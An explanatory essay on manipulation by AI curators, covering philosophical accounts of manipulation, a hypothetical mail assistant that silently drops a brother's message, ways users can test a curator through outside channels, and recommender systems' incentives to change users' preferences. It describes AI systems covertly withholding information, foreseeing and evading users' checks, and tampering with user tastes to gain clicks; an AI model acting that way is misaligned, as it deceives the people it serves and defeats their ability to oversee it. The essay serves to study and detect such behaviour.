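# Manipulation by AI systems that curate human experience, and how people can detect it

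## What an AI curator is, and what counts as manipulation

An AI curator is an AI system that selects, orders, summarises or withholds what a person sees, or that mediates the person's contact with other people. Examples include the software that ranks posts on a social network and an assistant that summarises someone's mail. Most writers agree that manipulation, broadly, is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment instead of giving the person reasons to weigh. But philosophers have proposed rival accounts of what makes influence manipulative, and the evidence needed to show that a curator manipulated someone depends on which account is right.

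### Two powers and a loop

An AI curator has power over information because it selects, ranks and shortens items and leaves others out. It can also have power over contact between people when it suggests people to meet, filters messages or drafts replies. A single action often involves both kinds of power. For example, software that files a friend's message under "low priority" affects both whether the user sees the friend's news and whether the friend can reach them.

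In *What worries me about AI* (2018), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, described a feedback loop that turns a fixed filter into one that adapts to its user. Social networks both measure their users and control what those users read. A system that does both can observe a person's present state (through likes, chat messages and status updates), change what it shows, and repeat the process until the person displays the opinions or behaviour its operator set as the target. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which software learns by trial and reward, is designed for this kind of problem, and it can work without a theory of the person as long as it has a measurable target and enough tries.

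Controlling contact between users strengthens the loop. If a user posts an opinion that conflicts with the target, the system can show the post only to people who hold the opposite view and will attack it. The critics are all sincere, but after enough hostile replies the user may well drop the opinion. If the system shows the post only to sympathisers, the user will think that most people agree.

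Chollet considered ranking algorithms a threat only in products that combine most of four features: they both perceive the user and act on the user, people spend several hours a day on them, they have a social component, and their owners profit from manipulating users and keeping them there longer. Social networks were his main example. On this view, a feed that cannot observe its readers is only a channel for old-fashioned propaganda, and Amazon's product recommendations are too marginal to matter. An assistant that reads and answers a person's mail all day would match social networks on perception, action and contact, whatever its owner's incentives. Chollet's essay is about what this loop of perception and action makes possible. How much the loop influences people in practice has to be measured, and his talk of "full control" goes well beyond what his argument can establish.

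### Persuasion, coercion, deception and nudges

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion with the example of a car dealership manager who wants her staff to work later. She can argue that summer customers shop in the evening, so late shifts mean more commission, or she can offer overtime pay. The paper counts both as rational persuasion because she openly gives her staff reasons or incentives that they can turn down. If she threatens to fire them, that is coercion, because it leaves them only one acceptable option. Coerced employees still see the situation accurately and decide, unhappily, to comply, whereas manipulation acts on the decision-making process itself.

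Deception means causing a belief that the deceiver takes to be false. Manipulators often deceive, but they don't need to. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to keep another person off a plane and tells him about real recent crashes. Much of a curator's influence is of this kind, because a curator chooses among items that other people wrote, and a selection of true items can mislead as effectively as a lie.

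The same paper raises the possibility that a curator coerces its users. A search engine fixes the set of options that its user sees, so hiding results from a user who depends on it is a kind of coercive power. This fits poorly with the car dealership example, where the staff know exactly what is happening to them, because a user who doesn't know an option existed can't complain that she was forced to go without it.

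Nudges are harder to classify. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced the term for subtle, non-coercive influences meant to help people choose better. Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), considers whether a surgeon manipulates a patient by saying that an operation has a 90% survival rate without mentioning the 10% fatality rate. Some evidence suggests that patients agree more readily when they hear about survival. Defenders of nudging point out that the surgeon has to put it one way or the other, and the makers of a curator could borrow that defence, since every summary leaves something out. The defence is weak because a man on a packed subway car will bump into other passengers whatever he does, but this does not excuse him if he deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

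### A message left out of the summary

In a hypothetical case, a woman has not spoken to her brother for two years. An assistant reads her mail and gives her a summary each morning, and she seldom opens the inbox. One night her brother writes. Messages from him have upset her before, so the assistant leaves this one out of the summary without telling her, though she never asked it to withhold upsetting messages.

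Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a weakness to steer someone's decisions without their awareness. The woman's case seems to fit, because she never knew she had a decision to make about answering her brother, and the omission worked because she had come to rely on the summary. Researchers still use this account for AI. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster (2026)*, a study of an interface that discloses a chatbot's manipulative tactics, defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user. Applying the account requires evidence of what the woman knew about the summary and what she could have found out. A companion article by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), counts an influence as hidden only if the person could not easily have become aware of it. The woman's inbox was two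 taps away, but it is not obvious that she could "easily" have become aware of the omission when she had no reason to look.

Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, thinks the hidden-influence account is false. His *(Online) Manipulation* (2022) collects cases of manipulation that is not hidden. In one, a father who does not want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She can see what he is doing, but she feels guilty anyway and cancels. In another, a woman who works in online marketing and understands ad targeting well sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she nears thirty, and begins to doubt her lack of interest in having children.

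Klenk also argues that the hidden-influence account makes manipulation depend on the victim's luck. If the woman happens to open her inbox at noon and finds her brother's message, the account implies that no manipulation took place, even though the assistant did exactly what it would have done otherwise. A victim who could have noticed also starts to look at fault. Susser and colleagues can partly answer this by calling the discovered omission a failed attempt, which can still be wrong. The father's guilt trip is harder for them to explain because it succeeds.

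Noggle's own account, in a 1996 paper, is based on the state the influence leaves a person in rather than on awareness. On this account, beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make them fall short of these ideals. The woman who reads the summary will probably conclude, falsely, that her brother has not written, and if she resents his silence, that resentment is misplaced too. A false belief is easier to check than awareness, because someone can ask her whether she has heard from him and compare her answer with the inbox. But Noggle meant the ideals as the manipulator sees them, and it is unclear what those would be for software. The philosopher Anne Barnhill uses objective ideals instead, and adds that falling short of them typically goes against the person's interest. If the brother's message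 was further abuse, the case against the assistant is weaker on her version.

This approach has persistent trouble explaining pressure. Nagging and peer pressure look like manipulation, but people who give in to them may have no false beliefs or inappropriate feelings. Noggle replied in a 2025 book that pressure gets people to act against their own better judgment, which is also a mistake. His entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this will convince anyone. Susser and colleagues object that the approach also counts too much as manipulation. In their example, friends parade martinis in front of someone who ought not to drink. The friends cause a desire that he has good reason not to have, but they do it openly, and the decision to drink is still his own.

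Klenk moves the test from the target to the influencer. On his account manipulation is careless influence, and it has two parts:

- someone aims to get a person to do, think or feel something by a certain method;
- he disregards whether the method reveals to her any reasons that she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk now uses the term "indifference" because "careless" made people picture lazy manipulators, when many of them scheme. The omission is meant to keep the woman calm, but it shows her no reason to be calm. A system that picks whatever lowers her predicted distress would pick it whether or not it gave her a reason. So the omission is manipulation, whatever she noticed or came to believe. The developer has the evidence about how the rule arose and whether showing her reasons played any part in it.

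The drawback of Klenk's definition is its breadth. He accepts that parents of small children and designers of well-meaning nudges can meet it, that coercion may turn out to be a kind of manipulation, and that manipulation is often permissible. The problem is worse with software, because ordinary optimisation takes no account of reasons unless somebody designs it to. Nearly every system that adjusts itself to its users' reactions will therefore count as manipulative, and the word no longer separates the alarming systems from the rest.

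Small changes to the case pull the accounts apart:

| What happens | Hidden influence | Faulty beliefs, desires or emotions | Careless influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent omission; she never finds out | Manipulation | Manipulation, if it aims at her thinking that he has not written | Manipulation |
| Silent omission; she finds the message at noon | A failed attempt | Manipulation, since the attempt is enough | Manipulation |
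| The summary notes that it left out one message from her brother | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Manipulation, if the only concern was to keep her calm |
| She told the assistant to hold his messages back | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Probably not |
| A length limit happens to cut the message | Not manipulation | Not manipulation, though her belief is just as false | Not manipulation |

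The length limit affects the woman exactly as the silent omission does. It doesn't qualify as manipulation under any of the three accounts because each, as its defenders state it, requires some aim behind the influence, and it is not clear that software has aims. The question is unsettled, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several possible responses: dropping the requirement of intent, denying that machines manipulate, saying that they do so in a looser sense, or tracing the fault to designers who took too little care.

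### Four axes for AI systems

Carroll and colleagues start from this gap. They study influence that an AI system learns to exert without any human planning it, and they describe it along four axes (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) without claiming to define it.

A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour raises its reward in training. One way to find incentives is to draw a causal influence diagram, a graph with nodes for the system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world and the quantity that training maximises. Suppose the developer trains the assistant on the woman's ratings of her summaries. Then a path runs from the omission to a calmer morning, to a higher rating, and so to reward. Because this path goes through her mood, the system has an "instrumental control incentive" over her mood. If independent readers score the summaries against the full inbox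 instead, that path disappears. The method is limited because it is often unclear which nodes to draw. An incentive also does not guarantee the behaviour, since a system with little data or little training may never learn it. Longer horizons give a system more opportunity to learn it, because some effects, such as addiction to a feed, take more than one step to produce.

Carroll and colleagues use a weaker notion of intent than human purpose. A system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how a behaviour affects some objective. This axis is meant to distinguish a pattern from an accident, which is the distinction needed in the case of the length limit. One approach they discuss is to consider whether a system would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world differently. Suppose the brother starts writing from a new address, and his messages appear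 in the summary for a week and upset her. If those messages then disappear too, accident becomes a poor explanation. But researchers have no agreed way to measure intent, and people can seldom inspect a model's objectives or its picture of the world.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably requires it. They argue that someone who is aware of the influence and assents to it is being persuaded, and someone who is aware and does not assent is being coerced. Klenk's baby advertisements fit neither category, since the marketing expert neither welcomed them nor had to obey them, and this seems to support Klenk's view. *Strengthening the EU AI Act (2023)* more cautiously treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, but one that backfires in some cases. Covertness is also hard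 to measure, because asking people whether a system changed their behaviour may prompt them to answer yes.

One proposal that Carroll and colleagues review is that an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. Whether the assistant harmed the woman then depends on whether her morning is compared with a full reading of her inbox, a rival product's summary, or the life she led before she had an assistant. If her brother wrote that their mother was in hospital, omitting his message harmed her on almost any baseline. If he wrote to insult her, the omission may have spared her some distress. One could drop the harm axis and treat all intentional influence as manipulation, but that would include software that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn faster.

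There is no rule for combining the axes, so they don't settle whether an assistant that scores high on incentives and low on harm is manipulative. An investigator can use them to decide where to look, but in practice the evidence is divided. The company that trained the system has the evidence about incentives and intent, while the evidence about covertness and harm is with the user, who may not know that she has anything to report.

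### Why good intentions do not settle the matter

The assistant in the example may well have served the woman's interests, but that does not rule out manipulation, as a second story about martinis from Susser and colleagues shows. Someone plans an evening of drinking, though he admits he shouldn't. His friends know that he worries about his weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them. He reads the articles and stays sober, which is a better decision than he would otherwise have made. Susser and colleagues say his friends still manipulated him, and that he would feel manipulated if he found out, because he would realise that someone else's reasons had moved him. The story is a problem for Noggle's account, by which it involves no faulty belief or desire. A curator can do the same thing continually, by choosing accurate items for their effect on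 the reader.

Whether such manipulation is wrong is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who manipulates a woman to stop her from going back to an abusive partner she has resolved to leave. Most people would probably excuse him but still think it better if he had found another way, which suggests that the benefit outweighs the objection without removing it. The philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that the objection remains because the helper imposes an end on her, even when that end is her own success.

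Shlomo Cohen disagrees. In a 2025 book, he argues that manipulation is not even typically bad, because so much of social life depends on small, kind manoeuvres such as calming somebody's insecurities. His argument has some merit, but his examples involve people who can read one another and respond in kind, so they do little to justify manipulation by a system that handles all of a person's mail.

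People can also ask for influence. Carroll and colleagues mention a user who wants a recommender system to get her to learn more mathematics, and Chollet wanted every widely used feed to let its readers set the goals. The woman whose brother's messages were held back might have been glad of it, but nobody asked her. A system that guesses her answer from her distress takes the decision away from her, even if it guesses correctly.

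Observers with good intentions can also make the opposite mistake and see manipulation wherever people make choices the observers consider bad. In 2015 the writer Sarah Skwire criticized the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller for this. In her view, they had inferred manipulation from purchases they thought irrational, often made by people poorer than they were. If the woman does read her brother's message and decides not to answer, she may have good reasons, and her silence is not evidence that anything steered her.

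## A curator that controls every source: could a person tell whether it is benevolent?

"The Whispering Earring", a very short story in Scott Alexander's *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (2012), describes an earring that whispers advice to its wearer and is always right. It always begins with "Better for you if you take me off." If the wearer keeps it on, it never repeats that suggestion and starts advising her on her decisions. The advice serves her own happiness and is always better than what she would have come up with. At first it covers only major decisions, but later it extends to breakfast, and eventually to single muscle movements, which she makes by reflex. Wearers usually end up rich and much loved, with large, happy families. None of the 274 recorded wearers is known to have regretted following the advice.

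A visitor named Kadmi Rachumion then investigates. He questions the priests who prepare the dead for burial, and they eventually admit that the wearers' neocortexes had wasted away and the parts of the brain that handle reflexes had grown. He puts the earring on, questions it for two hours, takes it off and recommends locking it in the deepest vault.

Kadmi learned about the wearers' brains from the priests. The wearers could not have told him, because they were content and, by the last stage, the earring was directing the muscles they spoke with. One of its late instructions is "Articulate the letter p". So he needed witnesses who had seen something the wearers had not, and whose words did not come from the earring.

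Suppose an AI curator supplies all of a person's news, search results and messages, chooses whom she meets, and filters what they tell her. She can reach anyone like the priests in the story only through the curator. No product has this much control, but the extreme case makes it easier to see what goes wrong in milder ones. Readers of the story know that the earring serves its wearers because the narrator tells them, but this person has to judge whether the curator is benevolent using only what it shows her.

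### Believing what one cannot check

Everyone relies on sources for beliefs they cannot check, which is called epistemic dependence. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) gave two examples of his own. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor, though he had gathered no evidence for either. He argued that such beliefs can still be rational. If A has good reasons to believe something, and B has good reasons to believe that A has them, then B has good reasons to believe it too, even if B could not gather or understand A's evidence.

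Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Many of the authors would not know how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. Someone who insisted on checking everything personally would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, so Hardwig calls complete intellectual independence a "romantic ideal".

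Hardwig's argument depends on the layman having evidence about the expert. A patient can ask other doctors whether a cardiologist is any good. Hardwig admits that this only extends the patient's dependence to more experts, but the cardiologist does not control those experts. Under a total curator, the other doctors' opinions also arrive through the curator, so the user's reasons for trusting the curator come from the curator itself. Hardwig accepts that laymen cannot rationally defer to experts if they have no way of finding out who the experts are. The curator's user is in that position, but she may not realise it, because she seems to hear from experts all day.

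The user's problem is also more about the curator's motive than its competence. Hardwig allows a layman to refuse to defer to an expert who is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. He thinks such charges matter more to laymen than to fellow experts, who can test the argument itself. The user has to hear about such faults to raise them, and the curator decides whether she does. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, notes that a person can lack good grounds to trust an expert's sincerity without having good grounds to distrust it. The user is roughly in that position at the start.

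### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought Hardwig was too pessimistic. He asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and ratings, signs of bias, and track records. Each can give a novice some reason to prefer one expert, though Goldman did not claim that they always settle the matter. He meant them for a novice who can look for evidence herself.

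A novice often can't judge an expert's premises, but she can notice when one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages to answer. Goldman takes this as a sign that the first has greater expertise, though not a conclusive one. He is warier of quick, smooth replies, because a well-coached witness can produce those too. A curator that picks both debaters can make one side appear to win by pairing a strong speaker with a weak one, or by cutting a good reply down to a feeble sentence, even if every word the user reads is genuine.

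Agreement among many experts looks harder to fake. But Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, and shows that their numbers add nothing to his word. Let H be some claim that both X and Y believe. How much X's belief supports H depends on this ratio:

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)

Y's agreement multiplies it by a second ratio:

P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)

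If Y is just as likely to follow X when H is false as when it is true, the second ratio is 1, and Y's agreement adds no evidence for H. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector" of X. This can be true even if Y is not a blind follower. If he agrees with X only 40% of the time, his agreement still adds nothing as long as he is equally likely to agree whether H is true or false.

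Suppose X and Y each believe 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and H starts with a 50% chance of being true. Learning that X believes H raises that probability to 80%. If Y independently agrees, it rises to about 94%, but if Y just copies X's belief, it stays at 80%.

A curator can produce the same effect with honest experts who have never met. If it shows the user only the experts who support H, and would do so whether or not H were true, their agreement reflects the curator's choice, and even a hundred of them provide no more evidence for H than the curator's own word.

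Credentials have the same weakness. Goldman treats degrees and professional ratings as a form of agreement, because established experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts consider fundamental. But the user would have to learn about both the degree and the university's reputation through the curator.

Evidence of bias is often the easiest evidence for a novice to find. Goldman cites a study of published cancer drug research, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who knows who sponsored a study can discount its conclusions accordingly. But a curator's summary can leave out the sponsor, and the user is no more able to find out who profits from the curator.

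Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. In his example, only an expert can say in 2000 whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day can see the answer. A novice who sees someone get many such questions right can infer that the person knows something, without becoming an expert herself. She can judge a mechanic the same way, by whether the repairs work. Track records also hold up best when a curator controls every source, because the curator cannot fake an eclipse or make a broken air conditioner blow cold air.

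Such successes show that the curator is competent, but a manipulative curator may be competent too. Being accurate about eclipses and train times helps it manipulate the user, because she then trusts it on matters she can't test. Its predictions can also cause the outcomes they describe. If it tells her that an old friend has lost interest in her, she might stop writing and the friendship might end, which would make the prediction look correct. She can't check many of its other choices at all, because she never finds out what would have happened if she had seen a message it hid or met a person it kept from her.

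### What an outside channel adds

All five kinds of evidence fail for the same reason, which is easiest to see in the odds form of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence, if the curator is benevolent) / P(evidence, if it is manipulative)

Suppose the user thinks a benevolent curator and a manipulative one are equally likely. (Two types are enough for the example, although a curator with good intentions can still manipulate, as the friends who planted articles about calories did.) If the manipulative curator imitates the benevolent one, the user is equally likely to see the same evidence from either. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 1 whether the user has had a day of good service or ten years of it.

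To become more or less confident that the curator is benevolent, a person needs an outside channel, a source of information that the curator doesn't control and whose use it can't predict. For example, if a woman's assistant left her brother's message out of its morning summary, she could borrow a neighbour's phone and ask her brother whether he had written. If the curator controlled every source, she would first have to find a phone outside its control.

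Benevolent curators make mistakes and leave things out, so suppose, using invented figures, that a check finds a discrepancy 5% of the time with a benevolent curator and 50% of the time with a manipulative one. A check then finds nothing wrong 95% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second, so each clean check multiplies the odds of benevolence by 0.95/0.50 = 1.9. Five independent clean checks multiply them by 1.9⁵, or about 24.8, which raises odds of 1:1 to a probability of about 96%.

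A discrepancy counts for more than a clean check. It multiplies the odds that the curator is benevolent by 0.05/0.50, or one tenth, so if the sixth check finds one, the probability drops from 96% to about 71%. The result also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who began by giving the curator only a 10% chance of being benevolent would reach about 73% after five clean checks.

These results assume that the curator does not foresee the checks. If a manipulative curator knows which items she will check, it can handle those items as a benevolent one would, and clean checks are then no evidence that it is benevolent. It may also foresee only some of the checks, and the middle column below assumes that it foresees 80% of them.

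| Clean checks in a row | Curator foresees none | Curator foresees 80% | Curator foresees all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 52% | 50% |
| 5 | 96% | 62% | 50% |
| 10 | over 99% | 73% | 50% |
| 30 | over 99% | 95% | 50% |

So an adversary that guesses well what a person will check, and when, raises the number of phone calls she needs to make from five to more than thirty. A system that reads her calendar and mail is in a good position to guess. If she phones her brother every Sunday, it can take care to tell her the truth about him on Saturdays. Rolling dice to decide what to check and when would help, as long as she doesn't look up the answer on a device that the curator runs.

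The checks also have to be independent of one another. Calling five friends who all get their news from the same curator is closer to one check than to five, for the reason Goldman gives about the guru's followers. What she checks matters too, because a manipulator that wants to separate her from her family has no need to falsify the weather. Finding that its weather reports are accurate therefore doesn't change the odds that the curator is benevolent.

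Rare distortion is harder still to detect. Suppose a manipulator distorts only one item in a thousand and otherwise behaves exactly like a benevolent curator. Each random check that finds no distortion then multiplies the odds that the curator is benevolent by only about 1.001, so she would need about 3,200 of them to reach 96% confidence, which is more than anyone will do. She would do better to check the few items where a manipulator would have most to gain, such as a vote, a large purchase or a quarrel with her brother, but she would have to guess the manipulator's goals.

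Even good checks measure accuracy more directly than motive, so a well-meaning but sloppy curator would fail them and look like a manipulator. That may not be a serious drawback for someone deciding whether to rely on the curator.

### How readily people stop doubting

All of this assumes that the user checks, and people usually check when they feel unsure. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to AI removes that feeling, or at least the willingness to act on it. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian animated film. Participants could always say that they didn't know. The researchers chose questions that the study's AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

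In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, against 6% among those who could ask the model. The model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers they had saved in advance, and the gap widened to 44% against 3%. In a later experiment, confidence averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. But across the three experiments that scored accuracy, with no money at stake, people with AI correctly answered 9.2% of the questions, against 27.5% for people without it. Some participants must have given up answers they would have got right on their own.

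Financial stakes helped a little. Marcoccia and colleagues paid participants ten cents for a correct answer, deducted ten for a wrong one and reminded them of this before every question. With these stakes, people with AI asked for its advice less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3) and were right more often (16% instead of 11%). They also declined to answer more often (8% instead of 2%), but people without AI declined 41% of the time. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of the stakes on willingness to say "I don't know", but the data did not support this. The stakes had a modest effect, and AI had a large effect with or without them.

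The last experiment most closely resembles AI curation because the advice appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it. With no money at stake, participants declined to answer 1% of the time with AI advice, compared with 35% without AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain these results, since the advice was usually wrong. This seems too strong, because the participants did not know it was wrong, and people who have found chatbots right about most things have some reason to accept one's answer about a turtle. The researchers say that nobody has tested whether the effect is as large when the AI is usually correct. The stakes were also tiny, and all the questions were of one kind. The researchers did not record whether participants who overrode the advice had looked elsewhere, so the experiments can't show how often people use an outside channel when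 they have one. The results still matter here because the participants could not tell from the answers that the source was bad, and most acted as though it was good.

A study of news judgments by Anku Rani, Valdemar Danry and colleagues at MIT suggests that people may also misjudge changes in their own abilities. According to MIT News' *Consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, about a quarter of participants felt they were getting better at detecting false news while their performance declined. The team labelled a fifth of participants "Dependency Developers", who went from relying on themselves to passively accepting the AI's guidance. MIT Media Lab's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* also reports evidence that AI can reduce belief in false information, so a person can be better informed with a curator but less able to judge it.

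### Nobody manages without filters

A defender of the curator can reply that people have always depended on filters. Editors, librarians and friends all decide what a person hears, and by Hardwig's argument she would be worse off trying to do without them. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, discusses a stronger view he calls AI Preemptionism, on which the outputs of an AI system that has shown itself to be reliable and epistemically superior should replace the user's own reasons instead of adding to them. A classic objection is that this encourages uncritical deference. A total curator raises an earlier problem, because somebody has to establish that the system is reliable, and the user can only learn from the curator whether anybody has.

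Ordinary filters also compete, so a newspaper reader can hear from her neighbour what the paper left out. Hardwig thinks that a talented enough person could perhaps stop relying on any given expert, but never on all experts at once, and most people are in the same position with filters. The reply is therefore a good defence of relying on filters, but a poor defence of relying on a single filter. A second AI could check the first, but if both run on the same model or draw on the same sources, their agreement may be little better as evidence than a follower's agreement with the guru.

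Some philosophers think that reliability is not enough. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, starts from the widely accepted idea that scientists who depend on work they can't check need to trust one another, and that trust is possible only between agents who can be held accountable. Opaque AI systems don't fit this picture. *Of Opaque Oracles* replies that scientists can rely on an opaque system without this kind of trust, using the example of AlphaFold2, which predicts the structures of proteins. The reply is convincing for proteins, because a laboratory can determine a structure by experiment and compare it with the prediction. The curator's user has no independent source to check the curator against, so for her the question of who is accountable remains open.

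### Opening the door

A benevolent curator could try to prove that it is benevolent by opening outside channels and making it easy to leave. It could keep a list of everything it withheld, let the user's sister read the list, and let the user take their messages and contacts elsewhere. Offering this is evidence of benevolence only if a manipulative curator is less likely to do so.

The earring makes such an offer with its first words. *Contra the usual interpretation of the whispering earring*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, treats this as a sign of good faith. It argues that an object clever enough to run someone's life flawlessly could have lied, and that anyone who keeps the earring on after the warning has in some sense consented. This argument has some merit, but all 274 wearers in the records evidently went on to take the earring's advice, and a manipulator that knows its warning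 will be ignored loses almost nothing by giving it. The earring also gives the warning before the wearer has any idea what she would be giving up, and doesn't repeat it later, when she would find it hardest to leave.

One reader of Alexander's post planned to wear the earring for a day or two each week, and to take it off for a month if it recommended something without a plausible rationale. Regular breaks are a better test than being free to take it off at any time, because they show whether the wearer can still manage alone and give her time to talk to people without it. But the plan's fixed schedule is predictable, and a good manipulator will always have a plausible rationale ready.

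Being able to check a curator against outside sources helps a user even if the checks never reveal its motives. A manipulative curator that can't predict which items she will check has to present most of them honestly or risk discovery. She may then get decent service from a system that would horrify her if she understood it. This lasts only as long as she keeps checking and the curator, or its owner, has something to lose if caught.

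### When the users are satisfied

The other obvious defence is that the users are happy. The LessWrong essay relies heavily on the earring's wearers having no regrets. Its author takes stimulants for ADHD and compares the earring to them, because even when off the drugs, the author endorses the version of themselves that the drugs produce. But a wearer whose neocortex has wasted away cannot judge the earring the way someone who takes stimulants can judge them on a day without them.

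In the comments under his story, Alexander made a related point to a reader who had said that if a life was good, it hardly mattered who was living it. He asked whether she would swallow a parasitic worm that would eat her brain, absorb her goals and then live about the same life, only better. The resulting creature would presumably be very satisfied with this outcome.

Users' satisfaction with a curator may be evidence against its benevolence. A benevolent curator sometimes has to pass on unwelcome news, which some users will resent, while a manipulative one can choose what it shows users to win their approval. If 90% of a benevolent curator's users endorse it and 99% of a manipulative one's do, each endorsement multiplies the odds of benevolence by 0.90/0.99, which lowers them slightly. On these figures, finding that all 274 of 274 wearers were content would be evidence of manipulation.

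The person giving the endorsement may not know where it came from. TecnoAndroid, an Italian technology site, reports on an Anthropic study in which 50 professional analysts worked with an AI agent that argued for particular methods. Afterwards, 77% of them justified their choices with the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% said the arguments came from the agent. It is unclear whether the others knew the source. They may also have found the arguments good, which is a legitimate reason to repeat them.

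It would be a mistake to dismiss every endorsement that a curator has influenced. School changes what people value, but nobody discounts an adult's gratitude for having learned to read just because school helped produce it. An endorsement should count if the person could have come to a different view, which depends on whether they heard the case against relying on the curator and had an alternative.

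Some endorsements are therefore better evidence than others. If the user agreed before she started using the curator, it had not yet influenced her, but she didn't know what living with it would be like. Her approval after a month without it is stronger evidence, although a month may not undo habits that took years to form, and she may only miss the convenience. Her approval would be stronger still if she had read everything the curator withheld from her, provided someone other than the curator told her what that was.

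## Recommender systems: the incentive to change users, and what X's feed did

A recommender system is software that ranks posts, videos, products or people for each user. Social feeds are the AI curators that most people already use every day. They control only some of a person's sources, so they are easier to study than a curator that controls everything. A user can't find out what she would think today if she had read a different feed, but researchers can randomly assign people to different feeds and compare the groups.

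The research has two parts that are only loosely connected. Computer scientists have worked out when a system trained to collect clicks can get more of them by changing its users, and have shown in simulations that software can learn to do this. Field experiments have measured whether real feeds change people's opinions, but the researchers who ran them could not see why the software ranked posts as it did.

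### When it pays to change the user

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, model a feed as a repeated exchange between a system and a user. At time t the user has preferences u_t, a list of numbers that gives every possible item a score. An item x_t is also a list of numbers, and her engagement with it is the product u_t · x_t, which is high when the item suits her tastes. Her preferences belong to a wider internal state, which can also include what she expects the feed to show her next. Each period has four steps:

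1. The system shows her a selection of items, based on what it showed her before and what she chose.
2. She picks one, most likely one that suits her present tastes.
3. The system receives a reward, such as a click.
4. Her internal state changes, in a way that depends on her old state and on the selection she saw.

Because of the last step, what the system shows her today affects how easily it can get clicks tomorrow. Without that step, it could do no better than learn what she likes and show it to her. Some tastes lead to more clicks than others, because there is more content to satisfy them, they are stronger, or the people who have them are more predictable.

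Whether a recommender system gains by changing a user's tastes depends on its planning horizon, the number of future periods whose rewards count in training. Suppose the system gets 0.6 clicks a period by serving a user's current tastes. It could instead change her tastes by showing her things she likes less for three periods. It would get only 0.4 clicks a period during the change, but 0.9 a period afterward. Over a horizon of H periods (three or more), the first plan yields 0.6H clicks and the second yields 3 × 0.4 + 0.9 × (H − 3), or 0.9H − 1.5. The two are equal when H is 5, and the second plan yields more over any longer horizon.

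| Horizon in periods | Clicks from serving current tastes | Clicks from changing tastes first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| 30 | 18.0 | 25.5 |

Designers often use a discount factor γ instead of a fixed horizon, so that a click k periods away counts for γ^k of a click now. If the exchange goes on indefinitely, changing her tastes yields more discounted clicks when 0.4(1 − γ³) + 0.9γ³ is greater than 0.6, which means γ is above about 0.74.

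This can happen without anyone at the company intending it. If the designer sets clicks as the objective and chooses a horizon of six periods or more, training rewards the plan that changes the user.

A system can also affect tastes that its records don't show. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system has identical records for them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The system's recommendations can also change a user's interests and opinions, which affect later clicks and therefore the system's reward. This gives the system an incentive to change opinions, just as a mail assistant trained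 on its user's ratings has an incentive to change her mood.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also define when a system acts on such an incentive. They compare the ranking policy the system learned with the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on what people like. If the two policies would recommend different things in any situation, the system is exploiting what they call user tampering.

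### Short horizons and hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that solving the problem by keeping the horizon below five periods is harder than the arithmetic suggests. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for any case in which an algorithm's own behaviour changes the data it later receives. They call an incentive "hidden" when a learner behaves as if the incentive did not exist, and they looked for changes in training that would make the learner respond to it.

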